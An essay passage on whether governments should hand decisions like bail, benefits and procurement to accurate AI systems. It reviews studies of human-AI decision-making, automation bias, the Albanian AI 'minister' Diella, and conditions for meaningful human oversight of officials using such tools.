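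A deeper obstacle to saying that the system itself has authority is Raz's claim that a directive can be authoritative only if it is, or is at least presented as, someone's view of how people ought to behave. A 30% risk of missing court is not such a view. A legislature or court has to decide that defendants above a certain risk should stay in jail, and any authority the rule has comes from that body. The model is more like a thermometer, which a doctor rightly trusts over her own hand on the patient's forehead. A language model that writes "detain this defendant" looks more like an adviser with a view, but it still does not acquire the judge's legal power, just as unusual wisdom would not give a stranger the power to grant benefits claims.

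Citizens are in a different position from officials, since a defendant does not follow the score. He may have reason to accept a fair bail system, and accurate predictions could make the system fairer, but that would strengthen the court's authority over him, not the model's. In later work Raz added the condition that authority is legitimate only where deciding correctly matters more than deciding for oneself. Some public questions may not meet that condition, however good the machine is.

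### What a prediction leaves out

An accurate prediction may not cover everything the law requires an official to consider. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that judges who sentence offenders consider deterrence and retribution as well as the chance of reoffending. Even when risk is all that matters, the law has to set a threshold for how much is too much. Lowering the threshold jails more people who would have done nothing wrong, while raising it releases more who will offend. Data cannot determine how many errors of one kind to accept in order to avoid the other.

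Defenders of the model can reply that judges already apply thresholds, privately and inconsistently, whereas a legislature could set one threshold in public and apply it to everyone. That seems an improvement where the statute requires a prediction, as New York's bail law did. It does not help a court decide what a vague standard means. *Artificial intelligence and real decisions* describes a system that predicts with 79% accuracy whether the European Court of Human Rights will find a violation, by comparing a new application with past judgments. If the figure rose to 99% and the court began to follow the predictions, the system would keep applying the court's past reasoning indefinitely, including its mistakes, and the court would produce no fresh judgments from which to learn that the law should change.

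Another reply is that the accuracy figures rest on a biased sample, because authorities see outcomes only for people they released or approved. *Old Facts, New Beginnings* (2021) gives the example of a program that picks job applicants for interview and never receives feedback about those it rejects, so its results can't show whether it wrongly rejects good applicants of a certain kind. Researchers can partly correct for this by comparing lenient and strict judges, and a benefits agency can do so by investigating claims at random. But no such method works for asylum, because a government seldom learns what happened to the people it sends home. These methods also don't fix a bad measure of the outcome. Arrest records, for instance, reflect where the police patrol as well as who commits crimes.

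Individual justice raises a separate problem from what a model is trained to predict. Reuben Binns, in *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2022), uses the term for the idea that an authority should assess each case on its own merits. He argues that an algorithm cannot do this because it treats people according to generalisations from others. A defendant may have missed court twice because he was caring for a dying parent. If no data field records the reason, the model treats him like someone who fled.

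Meehl anticipated this difficulty. His example was a formula that predicts with high probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows that the professor has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. But Meehl thought that experts see such exceptions far too often, and the failed overrides in Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's study fit that view. A judge's apparent insight may also be an untested rule, such as that remorseful defendants reoffend less.

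Language models weaken part of Binns's case, because they can read a letter about a dying parent that a conventional risk model would have no field for. But they cannot consider facts that nobody has asked about or written down. Individual justice therefore first requires a hearing, in which the person can raise facts that the authority did not think to collect. If a model would then weigh those facts more reliably than a human, individual justice alone is not a reason to stop it.

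### The same mistake every time

When one system replaces many officials, the same mistake can recur at every stage of appeal. Suppose a claimant can appeal twice, each time to a different official, and each official wrongly refuses one deserving claimant in ten. If the officials' mistakes are independent, the chance that all three refuse a deserving claimant is one in 1,000. Suppose instead that one system decides at every stage and wrongly refuses only one deserving claimant in 20. It will make the same decision on the same file each time, so the chance of a final wrongful refusal remains one in 20, which is 50 times higher than with the less accurate officials.

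Real officials are less independent than this, since they share training, guidance and often the same incomplete file. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that the moral problem is lost opportunity. An arbitrary refusal by one decision-maker is unfortunate, but the person can still apply elsewhere. If every decision-maker uses the same arbitrary rule, they will all refuse that person.

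Those who favour automation can fairly reply that a repeated mistake is easier to find and fix. One correction repairs every future decision, whereas retraining hundreds of officials takes years and may not work. Yet somebody has to make the correction, and in the VA and Robodebt cases nobody did for years. An accurate system could still make the initial decision, but the objection is a strong reason not to use the same system for appeals.

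### Someone to bear the moral weight

In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Susienka grants for the sake of argument that AI could reach the same conclusions as human experts. She thinks that a person being sent to prison for life or refused life-saving treatment would still deserve to have "someone who appreciates the stakes for their particular human life" make the decision and communicate it.

Susienka relies on the philosopher Stephen Darwall's idea of recognition respect, the regard we owe people simply as people, whatever we think of their merits. Judges, doctors and fellow citizens have duties that arise from their relationships with those they decide about. On this view, leaving a grave decision to a machine violates such a duty even if the decision is right. This differs from a responsibility gap because it can happen when nothing has gone wrong that anyone should answer for. Susienka adds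 that people who outsource these decisions diminish themselves, because they stop exercising the capacities that let them take responsibility for their society. She concludes that people should have a right to a human decision in some high-stakes cases, and that the public should deliberate about which ones.

One reply is that the less accurate decisions that come with this respect harm some people. If the New York estimates are even roughly right, courts could jail far fewer people without more missed hearings. A man who spends two months in jail because his judge predicts poorly may not feel respected just because she took his case seriously. Many officials do not even have time to take each case seriously. An examiner with a long queue and a few minutes for each file bears little of the moral weight of a decision in any sense that would comfort the claimant.

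I don't think this rejoinder is decisive, because accuracy and recognition need not compete. A judge could accept the model's estimate of risk, hear the defendant, decide for herself whether the law and the circumstances justify detention, and announce the decision in person. The argument from dignity is also narrower than it sounds. It is persuasive for prison, deportation or the removal of a child, but it gives hardly any reason to keep a person involved in granting a survivor's pension to someone who plainly qualifies.

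### Plurality and new beginnings

*Old Facts, New Beginnings* raises a different objection to algorithmic decisions, one that would hold even if the systems were fair and accurate. It draws on the political theorist Hannah Arendt, who thought politics depended on three things. Plurality means that people meet as equals but remain distinct individuals. Natality is the human ability to begin something new, which every birth brings into the world. Judgement means assessing a particular case while imagining how it looks to others, an outlook she called an "enlarged mentality". People exercise all three when they exchange arguments and reach a decision together, whether in a parliament, a patients' group or a school.

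An algorithm sorts people by their features and projects past patterns forward. *Old Facts, New Beginnings* warns that as algorithms take over more decisions, citizens, especially less privileged ones, will have fewer occasions to decide things together. Democracies need these occasions because people learn to govern themselves partly by doing it. Engelsberg Ideas' *The classical key to the AI revolution* similarly argues that democracy is a process of collective decision, so even a system that correctly identified what citizens would conclude could not replace their deliberation. Sorota, in *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI*, thinks existing institutions have prepared people to surrender decisions to AI, because citizens already vote every few years and leave daily decisions to others. He calls this a "paradigm of deference".

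This does not work as an objection to automating casework, because a claimant and a benefits examiner do not meet as equals to make something new. The claimant wants the examiner to apply the statute, and an official who treated each file as a new beginning would be dangerous. Arendt criticised bureaucracy, so it would be odd to use her work to defend its routines. The argument also should not depend on machines being unable to produce anything new, since generative models plainly can.

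The case for leaving decisions to people is much stronger for the policy choices that come before casework. Citizens disagree, and may change their minds, about how many people a city should jail to prevent one missed hearing, or what a disability budget should allow someone to do with their life. If a system answered these questions, people would lose the chance to persuade one another, however well it had predicted their existing opinions.

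### Diella, the minister that decides nothing

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a member of his new cabinet. According to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune (2025), the government promised that Diella would manage and award all public tenders, the competitions through which the government chooses private contractors, and make them "100% free of corruption".

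Legally, Diella is not a minister. A presidential decree of 12 September, quoted by AI World, gave Rama "the responsibilities for the establishment and functioning" of Diella. The Albanian Government's cabinet list mentions Diella only in Rama's entry. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reports that the constitution requires ministers to be natural persons, and quotes the legal expert Sokol Hazizaj, who sees no constitutional basis for an AI minister. The decree thus leaves a human being formally responsible, which is not the case for some other systems.

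There is also no public evidence that Diella has awarded a tender. It began in January 2025 as an assistant on the government's online services portal, and Shehu's *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (2026) reported that it was still a chatbot. Vizion Plus' *Prezantohet modeli i ri i Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (2026) dates Rama's presentation of a new model for centralised procurement to 17 November 2026. The Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, a government account of the event, says that technology would support every step but people would still make the decisions. Rama said that work on the new electronic system was ready to begin. Diella would assemble a file on each business from more than 40 public registers, and was still being prepared to help draft specifications and evaluate bids. In 14 months, the government's plan had changed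 from ceding judgement to Diella to supporting human decisions with a system that was not yet built.

This case therefore does not show whether a more accurate system should decide, because nobody has published a measure of Diella's accuracy. It is also unclear what accuracy would mean here. Software can check prices and tax certificates, but whether a more expensive bridge is worth the money depends on what the public wants from it. Rama's argument for Diella was about honesty rather than accuracy, since officials sometimes take bribes and software does not.

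That argument leaves out the people around the software. Prosecutors accuse senior officials at AKSHI, the agency that developed Diella, of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) notes that Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders, that the investigation continues and that nobody has been indicted. Prosecutors also suspect that someone kidnapped a technology entrepreneur and threatened to kill him to make him drop appeals against AKSHI tenders. A program that scored bids fairly would not have protected him. People who want to rig a tender can write the specification to suit one company, alter the data or frighten off competitors before any program compares the bids. Rama's own figures suggest that ordinary reform can achieve a good deal. He said procedures without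 open competition fell from 31% of the total in 2012 to 2.4% last year, when Diella was still answering questions on a website.

### What survives, by kind of decision

When a system has proven more accurate than an authority's officials, the authority should usually let it do sorting work, such as choosing which claims to process early or which bank changes to investigate. Being scored does not by itself deprive anyone of anything, so dignity is hardly a concern. The authority still needs to check some cases at random to find the people the system overlooks.

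Where a statute requires a prediction, such as whether a defendant released on bail will flee, officials should normally accept the system's estimate. They should depart from it only because of a specific fact the system did not have, and the court should record how those departures turn out. But detention is grave enough for Susienka's argument to apply, so the defendant is entitled to a hearing before a judge who answers for the order, even if the judge would be unwise to estimate the risk herself.

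Decisions about entitlement to a benefit are harder to automate because they depend on whether the facts satisfy a legal test, and their accuracy can often be measured only against other officials' decisions. A system can safely grant claims that plainly meet the test. Claimants need a chance to supply missing information before a claim is refused, and any appeal should go to someone who does not rely on the same system.

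Decisions about sentencing, asylum and removing children from their families combine predictions with judgements about blame, mercy or how much danger a person should have to face. A system may predict more accurately than officials, who should then take its predictions into account, but no record of outcomes could show that it makes those judgements better. These are also the decisions for which people have most reason to want someone to take moral responsibility.

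Finally, elected representatives and citizens should continue to choose the goals and thresholds, however accurate the machine has been. A system can estimate how many more defendants would miss court if judges jailed 1,000 fewer people, but the people who will live with the result should debate whether that increase is acceptable.

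## Do officials decide better with AI than without it?

A judge who normally accepts a system's risk estimates still has to notice when a defendant's estimate is wrong. Whether judges notice depends on them as much as on the system. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi therefore separate three questions about AI in court: how well a tool predicts, whether it predicts better than a person, and how it affects the decisions of people who use it.

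### Why a good tool may not help

A tool that predicts reoffending fairly well may still be no better than the judges it advises. Even if it predicts better than they do, it won't change their decisions if they ignore it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's ideal is for the judge to supply facts that the tool lacks, such as a gang tattoo, while the tool keeps the judge consistent. In practice, the judge's input may make decisions inconsistent again.

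Suppose a tool gives the right yes-or-no advice in 75 cases out of 100, and an official working alone is right in 70. With the tool, the official overrides its advice in 20 cases. If those overrides fall at random, about 15 of them will replace right advice with a wrong decision, and five will do the reverse. That leaves about 75 − 15 + 5 = 65 right decisions, fewer than either would have reached alone. If the official is good at spotting the tool's mistakes, so that 15 of the 20 overrides are corrections, the pair gets 75 − 5 + 15 = 85 right. The tool's accuracy, the official's unaided accuracy and the rate of overrides are the same in both examples, so finding out whether the combination works requires testing the official and the tool together.

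### What the experiments found on average

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well people did with the AI. To compare different tasks, they converted 370 results into Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary. If a test's scores have a standard deviation of ten points, a g of −0.23 means an average 2.3 points lower.

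The main result was that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). But the combinations did considerably better than people alone (g = 0.64, or 6.4 points on the same imaginary test). Both results can be true because the AI alone often beat the people by a wide margin, and people who had its advice closed only part of the gap.

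If the law requires an official to decide, the authority should compare officials who have an AI tool with officials who don't. On average, those with the tool decide better. If the authority is free to automate the decision, it also needs to know whether an official using the tool decides better than the tool alone.

The averages combine two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the two together did better than either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached 69%. This is likely because people who are good at a task also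 judge better when to trust the AI.

This is a problem for anyone who relies on human review as a safeguard. People made the results worse on tasks where the AI alone performed better, and models have improved so much since mid-2023 that there are now many more of these tasks. However, results varied greatly between experiments, and most experiments had people choose from a fixed set of options. When people had to produce something open-ended, such as a text, the estimated effect was positive (g = 0.19), though the true effect could be zero. Officials may therefore gain more from working with AI when they draft a letter than when they approve or reject a score.

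### Finding out whether the advice was right

In most of these experiments, participants never learned whether they had answered correctly. A typical experiment lasted a single session, with about 30 cases and no practice. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that such experiments give people no chance to learn when they can rely on the AI. They checked all 74 papers in the meta-analysis and found only ten with conditions in which participants saw the right answer after each case.

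Feedback seemed to matter most when the AI also explained its advice. When people got explanations but no feedback, they and the AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). With feedback the estimate was positive (g = 0.30), but its interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48, so the true figure could be zero or slightly below. One possible reason is that explanations make advice more persuasive whether or not it is right, and people who see the outcomes can learn which explanations tend to come with mistakes.

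But the comparison is only correlational, because none of the experiments randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not. Researchers who gave feedback may also have chosen easier tasks or recruited keener participants. Berger and colleagues adjusted for other features of the experiments one at a time, and the direction of the results stayed the same, but this cannot rule out differences nobody recorded. The positive figure for explanations with feedback is also based on only 24 of the 370 results.

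If they are right, public officials are badly placed to benefit. A disability examiner may hear about a wrongful refusal when the claimant appeals, perhaps a year later, but a claimant who is wrongly approved has no reason to complain.

### Following too readily, or only when it suits

Automation bias can lead an official to act on wrong advice despite evidence against it, or to miss a problem because the system did not flag it. The opposite is algorithm aversion, where people dismiss a tool after seeing it make mistakes. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, point out that researchers have studied the two on different kinds of task. Most research on automation bias concerns tasks with an answer that someone could in principle find, such as diagnosing a fault in a cockpit, while research on aversion mostly concerns forecasts of what people will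 do. The same official might therefore be too sceptical of a risk score and too trusting of a summary of a medical file.

Selective adherence is harder to detect, because an official who shows it follows some advice and rejects some, as a careful official would. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for both automation bias and selective adherence in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), which reports three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants chose which teacher's contract a school should not renew. They saw a prediction of each teacher's performance, from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other evidence that supported a different choice.

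In the first experiment, the 605 participants did not follow the algorithm more than they followed the expert. The second had 904 participants and varied the teachers' ethnic background. People were more inclined to follow a negative prediction when it matched a stereotype about a minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person, with no significant difference between the two. The third, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect that the childcare benefits scandal, then widely covered in the Dutch news, had made these officials unusually alert to discrimination, in which case the result may not last.

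Officials may also give in too easily to both machines and experts. The study could not have detected this, because it compared trust in one with trust in the other.

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, examined whether human oversight removes discrimination from AI advice. It covered hiring and lending rather than government decisions. The study involved 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, as well as interviews and workshops. Some participants received recommendations from an AI designed to be fair, others from a biased one.

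The overseers were as likely to follow the biased system as the fair one, according to the EU Policy Lab (2025), which ran the study. An earlier account by the EU Policy Lab (2024) says that they largely ignored the advice. These findings can both be true, since the overseers may have given equally little weight to good and bad advice. These professionals were therefore close to useless as protection against a discriminatory system. A fair system reduced gender bias but did not eliminate it, because the overseers still had biases of their own.

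### Bail scores in front of real judges

Dane County, Wisconsin, ran the first randomised trial of a risk score with a serving judicial officer. The score, called the Public Safety Assessment, is a points system based on age and eight or so facts about a person's criminal record. It rates the risk of missing court and of new crime from one to six, flags a risk of violence, and leads to a recommendation on whether to require cash bail. Clerks calculated the score for every arrested person, but the judge saw it only if the case number was even. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports that in the first 1,891 cases, showing the judge the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what the arrested people did afterwards.

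Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, used the trial to measure accuracy. Nobody can observe whether a detained person would have offended if released, but random allocation gave both groups about the same share of people who would. The researchers could therefore compare the numbers of released people who did and did not offend in each group to work out whether the judge made fewer mistakes with the score. They found that the rate of mistakes did not change.

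Their figures also show that a rate of agreement can overstate a score's influence. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 75.5% of cases when the judge had the score and in 69.9% when the judge had not seen it, so the score changed about one decision in 18.

Dane County would have done worse if it had followed the score automatically, mainly by demanding cash bail from people who would have stayed out of trouble without it. In the New York bail simulation, by contrast, a model outperformed the judges. The two results need not conflict, because the New York researchers trained a complex model on local records, while Dane County used a simple points system built for the whole country. Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested a language model in place of the judge, and it did worse than the judge, although models have improved since 2024.

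*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reported the final results. With the full data, the score did have a modest effect on decisions. Among people with a score of five for new crime, 45% could leave without paying when the court saw the score, against 58% when it did not. Yet 28% of the group with scores and 27% of the group without committed a new offence, a difference that could be due to chance. Missed hearings, days in jail and racial disparities did not change significantly either.

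Griffin and colleagues tentatively offer two explanations. One is that the score was poor at telling risky people from safe ones in Dane County. The other is that bail itself seems to have made little difference. They estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would behave differently because of it, so even a perfect prediction could not have helped much with the other 95%. The three questions therefore leave out whether the decision affects the outcome. If it doesn't, a tool achieves nothing, even if it predicts well, predicts better than the judge, and the judge follows it.

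A newer trial took place in four Utah counties, where judges decide on bail from paper files without a hearing. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 9,855 cases from it. The judges were harsher than the tool, and having its score made them more lenient overall. They released 18.3% of people without cash bail when they had no score and 23.6% when they had one. In Wisconsin, the same tool had nudged a court towards more bail for high scorers.

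Whether the Utah decisions were better with the score depends on how one weighs the harm of bail against the harm of new crime. They were better if demanding cash from someone who would have caused no trouble is a serious harm, but may not have been if preventing new crime matters much more. Imai and colleagues add that two people can receive the same high mark on an ordinary risk score even if bail would deter one and the other would offend whatever the judge did. They propose tools that estimate what would happen under each possible decision, but have not yet built one.

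Wider research on courts is consistent with the Wisconsin trial. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* notes that judges frequently ignore such tools, so adopting them has done little to reduce detention. In a laboratory experiment reviewed by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, people changed their prediction in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's. A pooled analysis of 22 observational studies found somewhat less imprisonment after courts adopted risk tools, but more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the effects on judges have been "at most modest", and that this should calm fears of automation bias. It probably should for bare risk scores, but it is less reassuring about a fluent summary that gives reasons, which an official may find much easier to accept.

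### When the score was wrong

A software fault in Allegheny County let researchers see what officials do with bad advice in real cases. The county's child-welfare model helps call screeners decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For over a year after its launch in August 2016, the program sometimes wrongly treated facts about a family as zero, and so displayed the wrong score. De-Arteaga and colleagues later calculated the scores that screeners should have seen for 11,802 reports and compared them with what the screeners did.

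The tool influenced the screeners' decisions, but they did not follow it blindly. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after its launch, but the investigations shifted towards families with high scores. The tool marked the riskiest cases for mandatory investigation, and a screener needed a supervisor's approval to override it. Screeners investigated 66% of all marked cases, but only 57% of those marked by mistake because of the fault.

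Screeners were better at catching scores that were too low. When the displayed score was a middling 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of the families whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the others. The visits that followed supported their decisions. Social workers offered services to more than half of the underrated families they visited, compared with 15% of the other families investigated in that range.

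The evidence is encouraging but has limits. Most of the errors were small. The benchmark was the model's own corrected score, which may also have been wrong for some families. More than half of the wrongly marked families still faced an investigation, though some may have needed one for reasons that were not in the model's data.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think that the screeners did well partly because they could still look up the original records, which correctly listed the facts the tool was missing. The screeners had also learned the job before the tool existed, and those hired later might be less able to spot an odd score. The tool did not explain its scores, and it is hard to say whether that helped. A list of the inputs might have exposed the fault on the first day, but it might also have led screeners to think they did not need to open the records.

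### Checking debt claims in Los Angeles

The most detailed test of a language model on this kind of work comes from debt collection cases at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County. Defendants respond in only 6% of these cases, and when they don't, the creditor can win by default judgment. That usually leaves the court's own attorneys to notice when a claim is too old or the sum is wrong. They review up to 30,000 requests a year and have about four minutes for each to check more than a dozen legal requirements in a file that averages 55 pages.

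Officials miss many errors. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had ruled for a company that buys old debts. In 4% of the cases a major defect should have prevented the judgment, in 10% the court should have reduced the amount, and 32% contained errors that the company should have had to correct before judgment.

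With the court's help, they built an assistant on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025 that newer ones have long overtaken. It deals with each legal requirement in steps:

1. A search picks out the four or ten pages of the file most likely to be relevant.
2. The model copies out the quotations and tables that bear on the requirement.
3. An ordinary program looks for each of them in the file, discards any it cannot find and replaces the rest with the exact original text.
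4. The model uses only this checked evidence to recommend "satisfied" or "not satisfied", with a short explanation.
5. The reviewer can click on a citation to open the page it came from.

These steps make invented citations unlikely, though the model can still misread a passage or miss a page.

The researchers then trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to work with or without the AI assistant. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case. The right answers were the majority view of three research assistants, who had checked every case independently.

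Students with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement, a gain of 5.3 percentage points, and 25.9% faster. The seven requirements differed quite a lot:

| Requirement | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment proven and claim not too old | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Debtor's address proven | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Balance proven | 86% | 94% | 95% |
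| Chain of companies that owned the debt proven | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |
| Evidence that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Valid sworn statement | 97% | 98% | 99% |

On six of the seven, the students and the assistant together were slightly more accurate than the assistant alone. Worledge and colleagues did not find this advantage statistically significant, so it does not prove synergy. But the AI was better than the students throughout, and in earlier experiments people typically made the results worse when that was the case. Here the students seem not to have done so, except perhaps in comparing the amounts.

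The accuracy figures in the table imply roughly 100 wrong recommendations in about 1,400 checks, and Worledge and colleagues report that the students caught most of them. To measure over-reliance, they looked for cases in which a student accepted a wrong recommendation and an unaided student had got the same requirement right. They found only a few such cases for each requirement, and the assistant prevented more errors than it caused. Still, the cases occurred with every requirement, so the citations at best reduced automation bias.

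Accuracy improved most where a reviewer had to search many pages for one fact, such as a date, that takes seconds to confirm once found. The assistant cut errors about the balance by 62% and errors about the last payment by 47%.

The results for the gravest defects are less reliable because there were so few of them. Unaided students rejected the claim in eight of the 11 reviews where it had a fatal defect, and aided students did so in nine. Aided students were much better at spotting claims for too much money, catching 17 of 18 while unaided students caught 11.

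The students also had up to ten minutes, compared with the court attorneys' four, and a website that took them through a checklist of every requirement. For the worst cases, the extra time and the checklist probably matter more than the AI. In a random sample of 92 requests, the court rejected none of the six with fatal defects, whereas students with the time and checklist but no AI caught most such defects. A court that wanted fewer unjust judgments could start by giving its attorneys more time and a checklist, if it had the staff hours.

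It is unclear which way the time limit biases the result. An unaided attorney with four minutes would miss more than these students did, so the assistant might help more. But a hurried attorney might also stop opening the cited pages, and earlier research links time pressure to over-reliance. The recorded times suggest that students needed nearly six minutes for the seven requirements without the assistant and a little over four with it, which is about as much time as the court can spare. But attorneys who have reviewed hundreds of files may work differently, and one four-hour session does not show how anyone will work after six months. The court and the researchers are planning a year-long study to find out.

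### When the combination works

The law students in Los Angeles could check doubtful advice against the file, which a judge cannot do with a risk score. But putting advice into words does not guarantee that it helps. Worledge and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with 206 law students in which software that highlighted passages in a legal complaint cut working time by 30% with no measured loss of quality. AI summaries of the same kind of document, which are much harder to check than highlights, saved no time and did not improve the work.

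Officials also need to know something relevant that the tool does not, and to give it the right weight. The Allegheny screeners had the phone call and the original records. Judges also have extra information, but most of those studied by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang used it badly. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the few successful judges were more reluctant to release people accused of violence against an adult or with other aggravating facts against them. The unsuccessful judges tended to jail people with out-of-state addresses, which do little to predict whether someone will misbehave. The study included only 62 judges, so this is suggestive at best, but it fits the idea that an override helps when it is based on a fact that predicts the outcome.

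A combination of human and AI that works well at first may not keep working. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 took account of how users change with repeated use. Users may learn when to trust the tool, come to accept everything it suggests, or grow so tired of its alerts that they ignore them. A trial that averages over the whole period can miss these changes. In Virginia, according to research that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, a sentencing tool influenced judges less over the years. Judges may also gradually lose the skill to decide without the tool.

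How an authority divides the work between officials and AI may matter more than how it presents the AI's advice. In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues examined, the AI gave its input and a person then made the final decision, so both often did the whole task. Only three experiments assigned different parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. Their average result was positive (g = 0.22), but with so few experiments it could easily be due to chance. The Los Angeles assistant came close to this division, because the software searched and the students spent their time judging whether the evidence was good enough.

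## What must an official know and be able to do to stay in control?

The law students in the Los Angeles experiment had time to check each recommendation and were free to reject it, but few officials can count on both. A person has informed control when they understand the system and the case well enough to judge the output, and have the power and time to reject it. Most authorities would claim that their officials have informed control, but an inspector would need a list of conditions to verify this.

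### Four conditions for the official

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a person can reliably avert a risk only if some available action would avert it and the person knows this, is able to take that action and wants to.

They call the first of these causal power. An official lacks it if their choices make no real difference, like someone with a stop button that doesn't work. The delegates in Australia's planned disability scheme have very little, because they cannot change the budgets they sign. An official can also have a power on paper that is too hard to use, so *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) separates a person's authority to intervene from the effort, time and expense of doing so. If rejecting a flag takes a form and a supervisor's signature, but accepting it takes one click, officials have less power in practice than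 the rules give them.

Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to act well in it. Officials need to know how often a neural network's score is wrong, what the system had no information about, and what will happen to the claimant if they accept the score, but they don't need to know how the network computes it.

Self-control is the ability to choose any of the available actions and carry it through. Tiredness and boredom undermine it. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone monitoring a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job in which so little happens that a normal person's mind wanders.

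Fitting intentions are those that suit the role, which here means intending to prevent harm while giving other interests due weight. Malice is the obvious reason an official might lack them, but a conflict between two roles is probably more common. For example, a personnel manager who has to prevent unfair selection and also pick the candidates who look strongest may find that the two duties require different choices. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) concedes that designers may be unable to stop people with bad intentions, but suggests that satisfying work makes good intentions more likely.

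Sterz and colleagues add that causal power, epistemic access and self-control are together enough to make someone morally responsible. If so, an authority that denies its officials any of the three cannot fairly blame them for what the system does. Officials may sense this themselves. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment with a drone that crashed, in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one and saw a weaker link between their actions and the crash.

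### From conditions to measures

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) adopts the four conditions but replaces self-control with agency, meaning that officials must be able to override the system when they should, without fearing the consequences. The change matters because an exhausted official needs different help from one who is afraid to override the system. The EDPS stresses that the duty to create these conditions does not fall on the individual official alone, and it groups its measures under the organisation, the technology and the operator. The table below rearranges the main measures by condition and adds a test that an inspector could run.

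| Condition | Measures in the EDPS paper | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Power to change the outcome | Working controls for rejecting or correcting an output, with time to use them | Have an official reject an output in a dummy case and see whether the result changes |
| Access to the relevant knowledge | Training on how the system works and fails, confidence scores, clear screens | Ask officials how many flags in 100 are right |
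| Self-control and agency | Decent working conditions, no penalty for overriding, tasks that keep people alert | Plant wrong outputs late in a shift and count how many officials catch |
| Fitting intentions | A clear role, ethical training, a workplace that values accountability | Compare officials' stated purpose with the targets their managers track |

EDPS attributes some of the damage done by Robodebt to a failure to meet the last condition. It says many employees processed debt notices without proper review because their managers wanted a high volume processed. Those employees might have passed the first two tests in the table.

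### Reasons and people behind the system

An official can meet all four conditions and still have little control over a system whose designers made the important choices years ago. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) therefore set two conditions for the whole arrangement of people and machines. They wrote about weapons that select their own targets but meant the account to apply more widely.

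Their "tracking" condition requires the arrangement to respond to the human reasons that matter in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on those reasons. They describe a program that told wolves from huskies by detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs. A fraud model can go wrong in the same way if it responds to late filing when the legal test is deceit.

An authority can test for this by altering a real file and checking whether the decision changes. It should change if the authority adds a letter proving that the employer misreported the claimant's earnings, but not if the authority alters only the claimant's nationality. The model's output does not have to change in response to the letter as long as the official reliably reads it, because the official is also part of the arrangement.

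The "tracing" condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do and accepts that others may hold them responsible for its effects. This need not be the person who signs the decision. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn of a gap when one person understands the system and another accepts responsibility for it. Programmers may know a weapon's limits but assume that the commander is responsible for its use, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon. A benefits agency can easily end up in the same position if its data team knows that most flags are wrong while the officials who sign the sanctions believe that most are right.

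They also argue that people who will depend on a system have a duty to check beforehand whether it will let them do their job, and that its designers must make this check possible. An official could reasonably ask to see the system's error rates before agreeing to sign anything.

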